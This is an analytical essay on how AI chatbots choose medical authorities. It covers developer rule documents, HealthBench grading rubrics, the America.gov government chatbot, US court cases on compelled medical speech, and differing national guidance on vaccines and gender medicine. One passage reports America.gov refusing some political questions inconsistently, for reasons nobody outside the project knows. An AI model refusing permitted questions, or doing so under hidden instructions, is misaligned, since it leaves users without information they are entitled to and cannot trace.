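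In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a paragraph against conversion therapy, and the approved reply begins by saying that "major medical bodies have found" that the practice lacks scientific validity. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI wants its models to defer to medical authorities, because the user asked for a one-sided paragraph and OpenAI included the example to show that the model shouldn't refuse.

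Other rules limit how far the model goes with an individual patient, but they don't help it choose between the CDC and the AAP. The model should give medical information and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. If a user gets dizzy on standing up, for example, the model may explain that a drop in blood pressure is a typical cause, but it shouldn't say that the user has the condition. In conversations about mental health, it should avoid giving diagnoses or recommending particular drugs.

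OpenAI comes closest to the problem of changing advice in its rules on uncertainty, which list outdated information as one cause. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. A confident right answer
2. A hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

In OpenAI's example, a model asked for the population of Paraguay should search for a recent estimate instead of quoting the 2022 census. The newest population figure is normally the best, but the newest text on the CDC's autism page is worse than the text it replaced. The 2025 rules don't cover an authority that changes its position for bad reasons.

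Two later changes could affect medical answers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update in August 2026 on how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This could help when users open a conversation by citing guidelines that don't exist, which Ping and colleagues found models accept too easily. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that in the October edition, OpenAI also asks models to follow relevant professional norms. Doctors are expected to take guidelines seriously, so this might make a model defer to guideline panels a little more.

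The 2025 edition allows a model to leave out content when local law requires it. The model must then tell the user what kind of information is missing and why, and identify anything the law required it to add.

### When a business tells the model to follow the CDC

OpenAI ranks instructions in what it calls a chain of command. Its own fixed rules come first, followed by its other system-level instructions, then instructions from the business that deploys the model, then the user's. The rule about objectivity ranks low enough for a business to override it. In one example, OpenAI approves of the model answering as an opponent of affirmative action when a business tells it to. Mowshowitz reports that the chain of command is fundamentally unchanged in the new edition.

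The invented clinic that told its chatbot to follow the CDC was therefore entitled to do so. But OpenAI also wants models to follow the spirit of an instruction and to set aside one they suspect is mistaken. A clinic that wrote the instruction in early 2025 presumably wanted parents to get accurate vaccine advice, and the CDC's new wording defeats that purpose. Some clinics, though, may want the government's current position, whatever it is. The new edition, which Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

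The chatbot can avoid guessing by telling the parent about the conflict. In another of OpenAI's examples, a business has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how many miles away the sun is. The model gives the distance in kilometres and mentions that it can't answer in miles. The clinic's chatbot could similarly attribute the statement to the CDC and add that the AAP and the large studies contradict it. This goes further than OpenAI's example, because the chatbot would be supplying evidence that the clinic hadn't asked for. OpenAI also makes an exception for instructions that a business has explicitly marked as confidential. If the clinic had marked its instruction this way, a parent might never learn that the clinic had chosen the CDC as the source of her answers.

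OpenAI gives retrieved text, such as the CDC's page, no authority to instruct the model unless a higher instruction delegates some to it. Raz calls this kind of authority practical. OpenAI's chain of command doesn't settle the page's epistemic authority, meaning how far the model should believe it.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic published its current style of constitution in January 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, describes it as an attempt to teach the chatbot how to think as well as what to do. *Claude’s Constitution* asks Claude to follow the evidence and accepts that this can mean disagreeing with experts. On contested political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself. Anthropic limits that reticence to questions on which informed people disagree because of differing values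 or ambiguous evidence. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly even if some people won't like it.

This gives Claude more explicit permission than OpenAI's models have to contradict an official body. That is useful for the CDC's autism page, but it could be harmful if Claude misjudged a subject that a guideline panel understood better. Anthropic's separate usage policy, in the version that took effect in September 2025, addresses some of that risk. It requires businesses that use Claude to give consumers medical guidance to have a qualified professional review the guidance first, and to disclose that they use AI. The policy exempts general wellness advice, such as advice on sleep or exercise.

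Google relies more on consensus. Under its guidelines for the Gemini app as of 2025, Gemini should not produce harmful medical information that conflicts with "established scientific or medical consensus" or with evidence-based practice. This rule gives the right answer on vaccines and autism, because the CDC's new text departs from that consensus. It works less well when the consensus is wrong, as it was about airborne spread of COVID-19 in early 2020.

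Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, from April 2025, forbids using the model for the unlicensed practice of medicine. The policy doesn't cover which medical claims the model should accept. xAI has published some of its instructions for Grok models. In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok to look for sources representing all parties on subjective claims and current events, and to assume that media viewpoints are biased. If Grok treated the CDC's statement as one party's view, it might give the agency and the 40 studies equal space, which would mislead a parent about the strength of the evidence.

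| Document | Test for medical claims | Contested political questions | If an authority changes its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec, October 2025 | Evidence from reliable sources | Describe the main views without taking a side | No specific rule, but check for outdated information |
| Anthropic, constitution, January 2026 | Evidence, even against experts | Balance, unless the evidence is clear | No specific rule, so the evidence decides |
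| Google, Gemini guidelines, 2025 | Medical consensus or evidence-based practice | A range of views | No specific rule, so it depends on the consensus |
| Meta, Llama 4 use policy, April 2025 | None for the model's answers | Not covered | Not covered |
| xAI, Grok instructions, July 2025 | No medical test | Sources from all parties | Not covered |

### Grading rubrics

Developers also shape medical answers through the tests they use. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations with grading rubrics by 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Another model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is:

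score = points earned / highest possible points

The physicians' judgement becomes the standard, and it can go out of date. Suppose a physician wrote this rubric in mid-2025 for a question about whether a newborn needs the hepatitis B vaccine when the mother has tested negative. (The rubric is invented.)

| Criterion | Points | Answer correct in mid-2025 | Answer correct in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
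| Reports that the CDC recommends a dose for every newborn | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Explains how a baby can catch the virus | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Suggests talking to the baby's doctor | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| States that the CDC leaves the decision to parents | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| **Total, out of 15** | | **15 (100%)** | **1 (7%)** |

By January 2026 the CDC did leave the decision to these parents, so the second answer was accurate, but it scored 7%. In March, Judge Murphy's ruling restored the older recommendation, which made the unedited rubric correct again.

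Researchers also use rubrics like these to reward answers during training. A model trained on this one in January would have learned to attribute a recommendation to the CDC that the agency had withdrawn. Its vaccine advice would still have matched the AAP's, so it probably wouldn't have harmed a baby. A rubric from 2001 would have been worse, because conscientious physicians could have awarded points for advice to avoid peanuts, and a model that already gave the correct advice would have lost those points.

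Only some of HealthBench's criteria become outdated this way. Others test whether a model recognises an emergency or asks for missing details, and good practice in those areas changes slowly. Developers could attach a date and a source to each of the rest. Then, when a guideline panel revises its advice, developers could find the affected criteria without having physicians reread all 48,562.

Kaul and Khurshid object to treating human opinion as the correct answer at all, even if rubrics are kept up to date. They argue that tests that do this make it hard to recognise a model that has become better than any human expert. They want developers to train and test models on what happened to real patients after treatment, so that models could eventually help write guidelines as well as read them. But a model can't learn from outcomes what a particular agency currently recommends, which many patients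 also need to know.

Experts can also shape a model's rules without being mentioned in them. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI says its principles for users aged 13 to 17 are informed by expert guidance and grounded in developmental science. If those experts change their minds, the principles will stay the same until OpenAI rewrites them.

### Source lists in health products

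AI products for health care often restrict what a model can look up. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that on 24 November 2026 OpenAI began offering businesses healthcare versions of its models that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and return findings with citations. OpenEvidence and the part of Google's AMIE that searches only guidelines work similarly.

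An index like this should protect a user from most of the bad information on the open web. Its citations also let a doctor check an answer, which is better than calling the answer "evidence-based" without giving a source. But whoever chooses what goes into the index has already made many of the decisions about which authorities to defer to. An index that included the CDC's website but not the AAP's would give a parent a well-cited but misleading answer. An index that held guidelines but no recent trials would have missed the LEAP results for two years.

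Anthropic's health product, launched in January 2026, can connect Claude to separate databases of ICD-10 codes, Medicare coverage rules and published medical papers. Keeping these sources separate makes it easier to distinguish official labels from evidence, if Claude uses each database for its intended purpose.

### Why the wording is so general, and what the public can't see

OpenAI gives several reasons for writing its rules as it does. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), it wrote that it wanted people to be free to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". In the 2025 edition, it adds that an assistant's purpose is "to assist humanity, not to shape it", and that defaults which businesses and users can change make a model predictable without making it rigid. General wording also has a practical advantage for every developer, because a rule that named the CDC in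 2024 would have needed rewriting in 2025, while the phrase "reliable sources" did not.

The drawback is that the public can't see which sources a model ranks above others. OpenAI says the public Model Spec may omit some details but is fully consistent with the behaviour it intends. It also allows for internal policies that models must keep private. In the comments on *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which discusses an earlier edition, one commenter relayed an OpenAI researcher's assurance that the published text was the full specification. Another replied that OpenAI should then have no problem saying so officially.

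A developer might fairly answer that it has no secret ranking of sources to publish. Much of a model's preference for one source over another comes from its training text and raters' judgements, and nobody wrote it down. Flathers and colleagues had to count mentions in models' answers to find out how heavily the models rely on the FDA. Published rules are also an imperfect guide to a model's behaviour. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Anthropic promises to report where Claude departs from its constitution.

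That answer doesn't cover a search index or a grading rubric, since people choose what goes into those. OpenAI keeps some policies confidential partly because a rule against revealing dangerous information may itself contain that information. A list of medical journals poses no such danger. Publishing it could help companies trying to get their material into the index, but they can already study which sources a model cites. OpenAI could publish its criteria for including a source and a log of changes, much as the Oversight Board wanted Meta to do for its banned claims. A paediatrician could then check whether the index still includes the CDC's vaccine pages and when OpenAI added the AAP's schedule.

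## Can a government require a model to give its official medical answer?

A government that runs its own chatbot can choose its sources, as any other developer can. During the COVID-19 pandemic, California's health department offered a chatbot that took its answers from the state's vaccination website, Government Technology reported. The restriction did little harm, because people mostly needed to know where to get an appointment and what the state recommended, and the state knew both. It's riskier to restrict a chatbot to official sources when people ask it what is true, and riskier still for a government to impose its answers on models that other people run.

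### America.gov

America.gov, the White House chatbot meant to answer only from official government sources, opened on 29 September 2026 and runs on Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. The administration had been less careful with RealFood.gov, a federal nutrition site that sent people's questions straight to Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options*.

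Gounder, a physician who reports for CBS News, asked the America.gov chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics, and reported that it got some right and some wrong. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, describes one of its better answers. Trump had said in August that the country was "requiring 72 jabs" for children. The chatbot answered that the United States doesn't require 72 shots, that the CDC gives guidance to clinicians, and that combination vaccines cover several diseases with fewer injections.

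A chatbot limited to official sources can contradict the president, because thousands of officials wrote those sources over many years. The sources can also contradict each other. The day after the CDC rewrote its autism page, CBS News found that other federal health pages on the subject hadn't changed. A chatbot searching government websites that day could have given a parent the old answer or the new one and cited an official page for it.

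America.gov soon began refusing some political questions. On its first day it told people that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. The next day, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it answered a question about fraud in that election with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections". But the refusals were inconsistent. Lotz (2026) reports in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that it refused her at about 9:15 that morning but answered a colleague in Arkansas, and that it was answering her again by the time her article appeared. Legum saw the same inconsistency on launch day with a question about grocery prices.

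Nobody outside the project knows why. Someone may have changed the chatbot's instructions. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz there could also be innocent reasons: a model's response to a borderline political question may vary by chance, Gemini and Grok may handle the question differently, and the site stores some answers for up to two hours. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to give accurate information.

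If the same thing happened with a health question, the cause would matter a good deal. A parent who got a refusal by chance could ask again, but that wouldn't help if an official had ordered the refusal, and she couldn't tell which had happened. She can still ask another chatbot. That may become less convenient in early 2027, when the administration plans to let people use America.gov for tasks such as enrolling in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

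### Kennedy's second opinion

On the day America.gov opened, Kennedy told a summit of his Make America Healthy Again movement that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He said it would free Americans from "medical tyranny" and from officials who tell them to trust the experts. He gave the example of an official who claims that a vaccine prevents infection and transmission, when AI "may say it actually doesn't do that".

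Ezekiel Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist, replied that Kennedy "obviously doesn't understand how AI works". He said that models combine what is in the medical literature, so they give people medical expertise. *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (Perrone, 2026) also quotes Emanuel as saying that Kennedy "wants AI to mimic what he says". Emily Hilliard, a health department spokeswoman, answered that Emanuel was describing "one narrow use" of the technology. She said that Kennedy wants people to use AI to understand their own health data, compare it with the evidence and make better decisions with their doctors.

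Kennedy is right that a model can help people check what officials tell them. In spring 2020, a patient could have used one to find the scientists who disagreed with the WHO about airborne spread. His example about infection is also fair for COVID-19 vaccines. But his argument applies to every public official, including the health secretary. A patient who checks the CDC's autism page against the research will find it misleading. Robert Wachter, a specialist in medical technology at the University of California, San Francisco, expects that AI will mostly strengthen medical professionals' recommendations.

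A chatbot that uses only government sources can't do the job Kennedy described, because it has nothing independent to check the government against. The public can still get that check from commercial models, as long as governments allow those models to contradict official answers.

### Rules for models the government buys

The US government can influence commercial models as a customer. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requiring agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful, give priority to scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily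 see them.

Guidance issued by the White House budget office in December 2025 requires agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as acceptable use policies and summaries of how a model was trained and tested. Agencies must also give users a way to report answers that break the rules. A vendor that loses its contract for failing to fix a violation may have to pay for removing the model.

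Neither document names a medical authority. On a plain reading, the first principle supports the answer that vaccines don't cause autism, because that is what scientific inquiry has found. But an official who wanted the CDC's new wording could cite the clause on uncertainty and argue that the model's answer should acknowledge that studies "have not ruled out" a link. The contract doesn't settle which reading is right, and the customer is threatening to cancel.

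The order covers only what agencies buy, so it gives officials no power over the version of Gemini that a parent uses at home. It might still affect that version if Google finds it cheaper to train one model for everybody than to keep a separate one for the government.

### China's content rules

China directly regulates what models tell the public. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". They also prohibit several kinds of content, including "false and harmful information". Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

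A technical standard issued in 2024 describes how companies should test for this. They must keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. A second set of 500 covers questions the model should answer, including some on sensitive subjects, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of that set. For medical information and psychological counselling, the standard lists as a risk any content that grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge or mainstream understanding.

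A government requirement to give the official medical answer is close to Google's test for Gemini, which relies on medical consensus, and most of the time it would protect people from quack cures. The difference is that the state can enforce its requirement and also decides which information is false. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, for spreading false claims after he warned colleagues about patients with an illness like SARS. He was substantially right. The illness was COVID-19, and he died of it the following month. A national inquiry later found the reprimand improper. A model that had obeyed the police in January would have told Li's colleagues that there was nothing to worry about.

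### State laws on AI therapy

American states have concentrated on mental health. KFF's *Different State Regulatory Approaches Reflect Open Questions About AI Mental Health Tools* (2026) reports that laws and bills in some states stop AI from providing therapy or advertising itself as therapy, while others deal with data protection, disclosure and patients' consent. Four early laws show the range:

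| State | In force | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies face limits on selling users' data |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies may not offer AI that provides, or claims to provide, professional mental health care |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI conduct it or make treatment decisions alone |
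| California | January 2026 | AI may not imply that a licensed health professional is giving its advice |

These laws govern what a company may offer and how it may describe the service. None of them requires a model to give a particular answer about what causes depression or which treatment works. Illinois can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, but it exempts self-help and educational material that doesn't claim to be therapy. A model can therefore obey all four laws and still give users accurate information about their illness, although a nervous developer may make it refuse more questions than the laws require.

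Trump has also tried to limit what states can do. In December 2025 he ordered the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs. Taken at face value, that principle would prevent a state from requiring a model to cast doubt on vaccines.

### What a state can make a doctor tell a patient

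American courts have decided very little about what a government can make a model write, but their many decisions about doctors show how a court might approach a law on medical answers from AI.

Many states require doctors to give a patient certain information before an abortion. In Pennsylvania, this included the risks of the procedure and the probable age of the fetus. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld Pennsylvania's requirement because the information was truthful and not misleading, and because a state may reasonably regulate speech that is part of practising medicine. The court overturned *Casey*'s protection of abortion itself in 2022.

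The "truthful and not misleading" standard gave doctors little protection in South Dakota, where they had to warn abortion patients of an "increased risk of suicide ideation and suicide". Women who have had abortions have higher rates of suicide, but the challengers argued that abortion wasn't the cause. A large British review in 2011 found that women with unwanted pregnancies had similar rates of mental illness whether they gave birth or had an abortion. The federal appeals court upheld the warning in 2012 by seven votes to four, reasoning that it would be misleading only if research had ruled out abortion as a cause. The CDC uses the same argument in its new text on autism.

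Courts haven't upheld every law that dictates what doctors must tell patients. In 2014 another appeals court struck down a North Carolina law that required doctors to display and describe an ultrasound image even to a woman who covered her eyes and ears.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made such laws harder to defend. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection. It still left room for requirements to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about one's own services, and for regulations of professional conduct that affect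 speech only incidentally.

Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion in that case cited a Soviet order from the 1930s as a warning. To finish a railway project sooner, the government ordered doctors to refuse workers' requests for medical leave and to hide the order from their patients. A confidential instruction to a model could likewise put a government's aims ahead of users' health without their knowledge.

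California then passed a law, in force from January 2023, that made it unprofessional conduct for doctors to give a patient COVID-19 "misinformation", defined as false information "contradicted by contemporary scientific consensus contrary to the standard of care". A federal judge, William Shubb, blocked it that month as too vague. Doctors couldn't tell who determined the consensus or how settled it had to be, and the advice on COVID-19 had already changed several times. Another federal judge had refused to block the law a few weeks earlier, and California repealed it from the start of 2024, before the courts had settled the question.

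*Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026, concerned a Colorado law against conversion therapy for minors. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who uses only conversation, wanted to help young clients who hoped to change their attractions or become comfortable with their birth sex. Colorado prohibited this but allowed counsellors to support a client through gender transition. Eight of the nine justices held that the law, as applied to her, discriminated by viewpoint. It therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that a restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar*, 2026). The justices sent the case back for lower courts to apply that test, but according to SCOTUSblog they strongly hinted that the law would fail it.

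Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, pointed out that psychiatrists once considered homosexuality an illness. MTSU's *Chiles v. Salazar*, an entry in a university encyclopedia of free speech law, quotes his conclusion that "reflexive deference" to prevailing professional views "may not always end well". The history supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that conversion therapy works, and the justices didn't find that it does. The encyclopedia describes a general consensus that the therapy is ineffective, which psychiatry reached partly by abandoning the theory that had justified it.

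Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought Colorado was regulating medical treatment delivered through speech. Her objection is serious because bad advice can injure a patient, just as a bad operation can. The Oxford Human Rights Hub article *Chiles v. Salazar* argues that the decision weakens states' power to protect children from harmful therapy generally. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban* (2026) reports that 27 states have full or partial bans. Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group, welcomed the ruling because it is suing medical boards in California and Washington over their policies on doctors who spread COVID-19 misinformation.

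### Would these rulings protect a model?

It's unclear whether a government can require this, because courts haven't settled whether a model's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, declined to treat a chatbot's replies as speech. A developer could argue that its staff chose what the model should convey, much as an editor does. Users have a claim too, since the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information.

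If courts do protect the output, they would probably strike down a law that made every model endorse the CDC's autism statement. The law would compel models to take one side of a dispute, and a state couldn't easily defend it as regulation of the medical profession, because a general chatbot has no medical licence. A law that made models deny the CDC's statement would face the same objection, even though the denial is correct. Courts would be more likely to accept a rule that a chatbot must disclose that it isn't a doctor. A required notice that accurately reports the state's vaccine advice falls somewhere between, because the Supreme Court ruled against California's notice in *NIFLA* even though it was accurate.

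It is harder to predict how courts will treat the bans on AI therapy. The bans apply whatever opinion the chatbot expresses, and Justice Elena Kagan wrote in *Chiles* that a law neutral between viewpoints would raise "a different and more difficult question", according to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law*. On the other hand, a therapy chatbot offers only words, as the counsellor in *Chiles* does. *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar* (Mauler and Osorio, 2026) reports that the majority also called its question "a narrow one", so a court could limit the ruling to human counsellors.

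None of this restrains America.gov much, because a government may generally choose its own message. It can also set terms for services it pays for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government forbid clinics to counsel patients about abortion within a family planning programme it funded. But in 2013 the court held that the government couldn't require groups it funded to fight AIDS to adopt its opposition to prostitution as their own view. By that reasoning, the health department could probably decide what a chatbot on its own website tells people about vaccines, but it probably couldn't make Google give everyone else the same answers as a condition of the contract.

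### Elected officials and true answers

Even where a court would allow a government to dictate a model's answers, it's a separate question whether the government should. The best argument for letting it starts from the fact that health policy involves value judgments. Somebody has to decide how much inconvenience a given reduction in risk is worth, and voters can remove a government that decides badly, but they can't remove the head of an AI company. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2008) replies to an imagined expert who expects to rule because of superior knowledge: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A company whose model told hundreds of millions of people to ignore their health ministry would be exercising considerable political power that nobody had given it.

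There is also a practical argument, strongest in an emergency. If a city orders residents to boil their water, a model that offers its own view of the contamination could get people hurt. Officials may have test results the model doesn't have, and a single clear message is easier to follow than several careful ones.

Both arguments support obeying official rules and telling people accurately what they are, but neither shows that an official claim is true. Estlund's reply also applies in reverse, because being the boss doesn't make anyone correct. If a legislature stops requiring measles vaccination for school, a model should tell parents so from that day, but the vote doesn't change how contagious measles is. Similarly, Trump could order changes to the childhood schedule and publicly blame vaccines for the rise in autism, but Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism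 Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence of a link by August 2026.

The democratic argument also depends on voters being able to find out how well a policy works. If every model must repeat the government's view of its own vaccine policy, people lose one of their easiest ways to learn that the policy has failed. An official label can also make a false claim more persuasive. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) describes recent research suggesting that people are more willing to share false claims attributed to authoritative sources.

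A government can therefore fairly require a developer to keep a chatbot from offering therapy, or to show the official vaccine schedule to anyone who asks for it. It goes too far if it requires the model to present a false statement as its own conclusion. A law that only forbids a model to discuss something falls between these. The model can obey such a law without deceiving anyone if it tells the user that it has left something out because of the law, as OpenAI's 2025 rules require.

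If a law compels a false answer, a developer could challenge it in court, where the courts are fair, or label the required text as the government's. If the law forbids the label, the developer may have to withdraw from the country. Withdrawal would prevent the model from giving the false answer, but a mother there could no longer ask it at night whether her baby's fever is dangerous. A developer might reasonably stay and have the model decline the one question it can't answer truthfully, if the law allows that.

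## What should a model say when medical authorities differ from place to place?

Suppose a mother in Copenhagen and a mother in Chicago, both of whom have tested negative for hepatitis B, ask a chatbot whether their newborns need the vaccine. Denmark's childhood vaccination programme doesn't include it, while the restored CDC schedule recommends a dose at birth. The chatbot should tell each woman what her own country's health authorities recommend, and give both the same information about the vaccine's safety and effectiveness.

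Medical authorities may differ because they face different diseases or work within different health systems. They may interpret the same studies differently, or agree about the studies but disagree about which risks are worth taking. Politicians may also have pressured one of them. A model that can identify which of these reasons applies can tell the user whether the difference should matter to her.

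### Denmark's shorter vaccine schedule

Denmark offers every child free vaccines against ten diseases, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Childhood vaccines* (2025). That is unusually few even for Europe. KFF's *Do We Want to Outsource U.S. Vaccine Policy to Denmark?* compared Denmark's schedule with 29 other European schedules and found none that covered only ten diseases. Austria's schedule covers 17.

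Local conditions explain much of the difference over hepatitis B. Scientific American's *Trump Officials Keep Comparing the U.S.'s Vaccine Schedule to Denmark's* reports 99 new chronic cases in Denmark in 2023 and more than 17,000 in the United States, about three times as many per person. Denmark tests practically every pregnant woman, but the United States tests only about 85%, and many of those who test positive never get treatment. The American system therefore misses more infected mothers, which makes the vaccine dose at birth more useful there. Before 1991 the United States tried vaccinating only people at high risk, and thousands of children caught the virus from someone else in the household.

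The same applies to RSV, a virus that can put infants in hospital. Danish parents share about a year of paid leave, so their babies may be exposed to fewer infections, and hospital care is free if a baby falls ill. In Michigan Public's *Should the U.S. model its vaccine policy on Denmark's?* (2025), the epidemiologist William Moss says doubts about the vaccines' safety or effectiveness are not why European schedules differ.

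Denmark also made a judgement about trust. *Assessment of the U.S. Childhood and Adolescent Immunization Schedule* (Høeg and Kulldorff, 2026), which made the US health department's case for a shorter schedule, quotes the Danish authority's worry that adding a vaccine "which some consider less important" could make parents less willing to accept the others. The concern is sensible, and the paper points out that American coverage for measles, mumps and rubella fell from 95.2% to 92.7% in four years. But withdrawing a vaccine that families have used for decades is different from declining to add one, because parents may take the withdrawal as a sign that the vaccine was dangerous.

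If a mother in Chicago asks why her baby needs a vaccine that Danish babies don't get, the model can tell her that American doctors haven't missed anything about the vaccine that Danish doctors know.

### What the reviews of youth gender medicine found

Local conditions explain much less of the dispute over medical care for minors with gender dysphoria, the DSM's diagnosis for distress over gender incongruence. Puberty blockers, which pause puberty by suppressing sex hormones, work the same way in Stockholm and Boston. So do testosterone and oestrogen, which some older teenagers take to develop features of the other sex.

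Reviewers often use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. The Endocrine Society (2026), an association of hormone specialists, explained in a letter to the US government that randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low or very low. Nearly all the research on these treatments is observational.

For England's Cass Review, a University of York team assessed 50 studies of puberty blockers and 53 of hormones, and judged only one in each group to be of high quality. A South African review, *Rapid Review of Gender-Affirming Healthcare for Children and Adolescents*, reports that in the hormone studies, body satisfaction and general functioning improved in several groups of patients and showed no measurable change in others. It describes the certainty of all that evidence as low or very low. Researchers at McMaster University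 in Canada, where GRADE partly originated, gave similar ratings in their reviews of patients under 26. The Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine, a group sceptical of these treatments, commissioned the McMaster reviews.

A treatment may work even when the evidence for it is of low certainty. Suppose 100 teenagers are less depressed after a year on hormones. The hormones may have helped, but so may the therapy many were also having, or simply time, since people tend to seek help when they feel worst. Without a similar group who didn't take hormones, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

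Other reviewers draw more favourable conclusions from much the same research. *Psychological and Physical Health Outcomes Associated with Gender-Affirming Medical Care* concludes that the treatments have positive implications for mental health, including less depression and self-harm. It also lists risks to bone density and fertility and calls for better studies. The South African review says that the York and McMaster teams worked in "politicised contexts" and marked down the evidence extensively. Politics can't be the whole explanation for the low ratings, though, because the Endocrine Society's own guideline had already rated the evidence for puberty blockers as low quality in 2017.

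### England, Sweden and Finland

In 2020, Finland's national council on health services recommended psychological support as the initial treatment for minors with gender dysphoria, with hormones considered case by case after careful assessment. Sweden's health board said in 2022 that the risks of puberty blockers and hormones probably outweigh the benefits for most minors, and advised doctors to use them only in exceptional cases or in research. Neither country banned these treatments altogether.

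In England, the paediatrician Hilary Cass published her final report for the National Health Service (NHS) in April 2024. She found the evidence weak, recommended that the NHS offer puberty blockers only within research, and advised extreme caution about hormones before 18. The NHS had already stopped prescribing blockers routinely in March. The British government then restricted private prescriptions, and in December 2024 it made those restrictions indefinite, with a review planned for 2027.

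People on both sides quote Cass selectively. The Endocrine Society points out that she didn't recommend a ban on medical care and wrote that "for some, the best outcome will be transition". It also says that critics, including the British Medical Association, have questioned her methods. A model misreports Cass if it cites her as proof that the treatments don't work, or if it leaves out how weak she found the evidence.

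German, Austrian and Swiss medical societies issued a joint guideline in 2025 that still allows puberty blockers and hormones after individual assessment, so it would also be wrong to say that "Europe" has turned against these treatments.

### What the American bodies recommend

The US health department published a 409-page report on 1 May 2025. According to Health Law Advisor's *CMS Seeks to Ban Hospitals from Providing Gender-Affirming Care to Minors* (2025), the report recommended psychotherapy as a "noninvasive alternative" to hormones and surgery. The evidence for that recommendation is also weak. The York team found only ten studies of psychological support for these patients and rated nine of them low quality.

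In February 2026, the American Society of Plastic Surgeons advised surgeons to wait until a patient is at least 19 before performing gender surgery. Its *Position Statement on Gender Surgery for Children and Adolescents* (2026) found insufficient evidence that the benefits of hormones and surgery outweigh the risks for minors. The statement isn't a clinical guideline. The society didn't do its own systematic review and relied heavily on the Cass Review and the health department's report, so a model shouldn't count the statement as a third independent assessment of the evidence.

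The World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH) last revised its standards of care in 2022. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that WPATH still supported surgery for some minors, case by case and without a definite age cutoff. The AAP said the same month that it had no "blanket recommendation for surgery for minors" and that doctors, patients and families should decide (Michigan Public, *Trump administration lauds plastic surgeons' statement on trans surgery for minors*, 2026).

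| Body | Date of position | Recommendation for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Endocrine Society | 2017, restated February 2026 | No drugs before puberty. Blockers for some after it starts, and hormones usually from about 16 |
| AAP | 2018, reaffirmed 2023 | Access to individual care, including blockers and hormones |
| WPATH | 2022, restated on surgery February 2026 | Blockers, hormones and some surgery after assessment |
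| US health department | May 2025 | Psychotherapy instead of hormones or surgery |
| American Society of Plastic Surgeons | February 2026 | No surgery before 19, and doubts about hormones |

Surgery is the smallest part of this care but gets much of the attention. Michigan Public cites a study that found an average of 800 chest operations a year on American patients aged 18 and under from 2016 to 2020. The Endocrine Society cites an analysis in which about 85% of adolescents diagnosed with gender dysphoria had no prescription for puberty blockers or hormones.

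Models can easily report a change of position that didn't happen. After the plastic surgeons' statement, the American Medical Association said that surgery on minors should generally wait until adulthood. The Washington Examiner's *AMA flip-flops on gender surgeries for minors* treated this as a reversal, but the association's chairman wrote that the media had misrepresented its position and that it still supported gender-affirming care as medically necessary.

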